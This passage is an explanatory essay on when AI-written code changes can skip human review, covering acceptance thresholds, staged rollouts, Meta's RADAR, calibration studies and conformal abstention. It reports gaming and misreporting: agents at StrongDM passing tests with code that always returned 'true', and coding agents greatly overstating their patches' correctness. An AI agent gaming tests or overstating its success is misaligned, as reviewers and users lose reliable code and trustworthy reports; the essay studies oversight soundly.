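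A documentation fix that tells administrators to turn off a security setting should meet the same reliability threshold as a change to the login code, so the type of file a patch changes isn't enough to determine its threshold.

### Making a wrong acceptance cheaper

Anything that limits the damage from a wrong acceptance reduces *L* and therefore the threshold. A documentation fix has a low threshold partly because maintainers can reverse it in minutes.

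For riskier changes, a team can release a patch to a few users first and watch for problems. Suppose the login patch goes to 5% of users, and monitoring reveals 80% of wrong patches before the full release. The expected loss from a wrong patch is then

$$0.8 \times 0.05 \times 99B + 0.2 \times 99B \approx 24B$$

This reduces the threshold from 99% to 96%, so the team can tolerate four times as many errors. Better monitoring would lower the threshold more than a smaller first stage would. Detecting 95% of wrong patches would bring it down to about 91%, while cutting the first stage to 1% of users would leave it above 95%.

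However, monitoring mostly catches faults with visible effects, such as crashes or failed logins. A patch that lets anyone log in without a password might raise no alarm until someone exploits it.

### Leaving a known flaw open

Rejecting a patch can also harm users if it leaves them exposed to a known flaw. OpenSSF warns that attackers already use AI, and cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in a year.

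In the formula, *B* includes the harm that the flaw would have done, because a correct patch prevents it. If attackers learned of the login flaw and *B* became 33 times as large, the threshold would fall from 99% to 75%. *L* can change too. A patch that fails to close the flaw may do little direct damage compared with having no patch, but it may lead people to stop looking for a proper fix.

A slow review leaves the flaw unpatched for longer. If users can do without the affected feature for a few days, switching it off may be safer than leaving it on during the review or rushing the patch.

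### When a further check is worth buying

A further check is worth buying when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost, including the delay and the good candidates it rejects. Suppose a check accepts a share *t* of correct candidates and a share *f* of wrong ones, and costs *c*, including the delay. For a candidate that the team would otherwise accept, the check is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)(1-f)L > c + p(1-t)B$$

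The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents by stopping wrong candidates. The last term is the expected value of the correct candidates it rejects.

The table shows the most a team should pay for the checker from the earlier examples, which accepts 95% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The table uses a *B* of $100 and an *L* of $900, so the threshold is 90%.

| Probability of being correct before the check | Decision without the check | Most the check is worth |
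|---|---|---|
| 50% | Reject | $0 |
| 80% | Reject | $40.00 |
| 90% | Either | $67.50 |
| 95% | Accept | $31.25 |
| 99% | Accept | $2.25 |

The check is most valuable when the candidate's probability of being correct is at the threshold for acceptance. If that probability is 50%, a candidate that passes the check still has only an 83% chance of being correct, so the team would reject it anyway. At 99%, the check is worth about a minute of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. A system that is actually right 99% of the time therefore needs little human review for decisions with these stakes.

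#### Good fixes lost

Strict checks can discard many good fixes. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters at Google on an agent that had tried 20 times to fix each of 174 bugs. One model read each bug report and dropped bugs the agent would probably fail to fix. Another wrote down what a correct fix would need and judged the patches against that description.

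Without the filters, 11% of single attempts passed a hidden test. The strictest setting raised this to 53%, but left only 12 of the 174 bugs with a patch to show a developer. The agent had fixed 47 of the bugs at least once, and by the paper's rates, dropping bugs based only on their reports lost about 30 of those. This could still be worthwhile when nine in ten patches would waste a developer's time, but it would be a poor choice for security flaws that attackers already know about.

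#### Checking only some steps

A team can also save money by checking only where a mistake seems likely. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the individual steps a coding agent takes, such as opening a file or editing a line. A small model scores each proposed step. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives, and the small model picks one.

These are the results on SWE-bench Verified for an agent running the model MiniMax-M2.7:

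| Where the agent compared alternatives | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| At low-scoring steps | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| At every step, judged by an untrained small model | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| At every step, judged by MiniMax-M2.7 itself | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |

The gain of 1.7 points is close to the variation between repeated runs, so it may be partly luck. The saving is clearer, because checking every step cost at least twice as much as selective checking and solved no more tasks. However, the cost figures exclude running the small model. SWE-Verifier checks individual steps, not finished patches, so it can make an agent more efficient but can't be used to decide which patches to merge.

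### How much evidence a reliability claim needs

A team needs a track record before it can claim that a system is right 99% of the time. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To support an error rate below *e* with 95% confidence, the team needs enough cases that

$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05$$

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
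|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Someone also has to determine whether each case was correct, using a more reliable method than the check the team hopes to drop. If a careful review takes 30 to 60 minutes, 299 patches would take about 150 to 300 hours. The cases must also be independent, because 300 patches that apply the same edit to different files are closer to one case than to 300.

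Laboratories can rarely collect this much evidence about hypotheses. The published results for Co-Scientist, for example, include only 11 single drugs and targets. But a low threshold requires much less evidence. Two successes in seven tests would support a hit rate above 5%, which is enough to justify sending similar hypotheses to the cheap assay.

#### Meta's track records

Meta's RADAR system lets some AI-written code changes skip human review based on past results (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). For one main group of AI-written changes, RADAR keeps a separate record for each *runbook*, a set of standing instructions for one type of change, such as removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no serious incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected, and produced a minimum number of merged changes.

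Each change must then pass further checks. One model estimates the change's risk of causing an incident. By default, only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% for runbooks with strong records. A language model must also read the code and judge it safe. RADAR waits before merging so that a person can object, and a daily cap limits the damage one faulty runbook can do.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes, including some written by people. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause harm, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In one example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then cause incidents at about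 7% of the rate of the flagged ones, whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would be to send a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count how many they would have stopped.

#### A new model, codebase or field

A track record applies to one system doing one kind of work, and any change to either makes it weaker evidence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. A new codebase has different tests and conventions, and in METR's study, test results were much less reliable for some projects than for others. A model may rank hypotheses less well in a new scientific field, as Igoe and colleagues' model did.

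When a system changes, its old record is still a reasonable first guess, but a team should tighten its checks and relax them again as new results arrive. Continuing to review a random sample also helps. A project that merges 600 patches a month and reviews 5% of them would check 30. If all 30 were correct, that would support an error rate below 10%, but the project would need ten months of such results to support one below 1%.

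### Calibrated confidence

The threshold applies to the probability that a particular candidate is correct, but a track record gives only an average across candidates. A system's own confidence could provide that probability if it were *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the candidates it rates as 90% likely to be correct are correct.

AI agents are often far from calibrated. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and then estimate whether their patches were correct:

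| Model | Average estimate | Actually passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Some of that benchmark's tasks are broken, so some of the failed patches may have been correct. Even so, the models were probably much too confident.

Models gave better estimates of whether a patch was correct when they were asked to look for bugs first. For example, one patch that failed was meant to make a book identifier appear in an online library's search results. With the ordinary prompt, a model gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs first, the model noticed that another function still left the identifier out, and it gave the patch a 25% chance.

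A team can also correct the estimates using past results. This almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, but it couldn't make the model better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. The model ranked a correct patch above a wrong one only 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. If 35% of patches were correct, a system that gave every patch a 35% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

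A single correction to a model's confidence scores may not suit every patch. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) covers 14 models and reports better calibration when the correction varies between patches, based on the model's confidence in smaller parts of each edit.

Calibration at each step of a long task also doesn't give the probability that the whole task succeeds. When each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35% if errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and zero if no two ever occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that errors within a run are related. In their experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken alone.

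### Abstention and conformal methods

A system *abstains* when it declines a task or hands it to a person. Choosing when to abstain is difficult. *Conformal methods* use past cases with known outcomes to set a cut-off for the system's confidence score. They guarantee a limit on errors without assuming that the scores are calibrated.

Suppose a project has a checker's scores for 99 patches that turned out to be wrong. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and accepts only new patches that score above the 95th. If a new wrong patch is the same kind of patch as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only five of those places are above the cut-off, so the patch has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

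This guarantee limits the false acceptance rate, so precision still depends on the base rate. If only a tenth of new patches were correct and all the correct ones passed, up to 31% of the accepted patches would be wrong. The guarantee also fails if the new wrong patches are more convincing than the old ones, which is likely after the model changes.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, use a related method called Learn Then Test. Their system, CodeRefuser, has a model write tests and many programs for the same task, then groups the programs that give the same outputs. If the outputs differ too much across programs, the system abstains. The researchers choose the cut-off using tasks with trusted tests, which lets them guarantee, with a confidence level such as 90%, that the average risk stays below a chosen limit.

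Declined tasks count as zero risk in that average. If CodeRefuser declined 90% of tasks and failed on half of those it attempted, its average risk would be only 5%. A team that wants to accept programs without review should therefore also measure how often the system fails on the tasks it attempts.

The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that rules from one dataset worked well on another, but both datasets contain short Python exercises. Their result doesn't show that the same would hold for patches to large projects, where the model may also produce the same wrong interpretation of what users want every time.

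### Should a person still review everything?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian require a person to review every change, citing security and the need for human responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that removing human review upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. A technical argument for human review is that a person may know what users want when the agent that wrote the patch and the agent that tested it share the same misunderstanding.

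Requiring a reviewer doesn't guarantee a useful review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies that found that many agent-written pull requests received no human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that keeping "a human in the loop" is too weak a standard, because that person may see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop the change.

Others would adjust the amount of review to the risk, as Meta does. JetBrains suggests doing this within a single change, with tools that show reviewers which parts are riskiest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) recommends also considering uncertainty and the available evidence, and warns that polished code no longer shows that a person understands it. The best argument for this position is that reviewers' time is limited, so reviewing harmless changes leaves less time for dangerous ones.

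Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company suggests that reviewers are already focusing more on design and intent. Of those who compared their reviews with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% reported this shift and 14% disagreed. However, developers who used AI to review code didn't report less trouble keeping up, so adding an AI reviewer may not free much time by itself.

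Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. The paper contends that people already miss deep bugs and tend to approve AI code without real scrutiny when it looks right and passes its tests, so compulsory human review slows the project without making it safer. Monperrus would still keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person, so in practice this position is close to adjusting review to risk.

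Monperrus's argument is weakest in its evidence that agents are ready, which comes partly from SWE-bench scores. Those scores count some wrong patches as successes. To catch an AI reviewer's mistakes, Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, but agents often agree on a wrong answer. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted success or failure on each task before any work began. They made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

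The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, has a rule that "code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Early on, the team's agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, often storing them apart from the code, and a language model estimates how often the software would satisfy them. Agents run thousands of these scenarios an hour against copies of services such as Slack and Jira, far more than people could run by hand.

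This is a serious attempt to replace review with something better, but McCarthy doesn't report how often the accepted code is wrong. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, the team would need to check about 299 accepted changes independently and find them all correct, and its rule excludes the most obvious way to do that.
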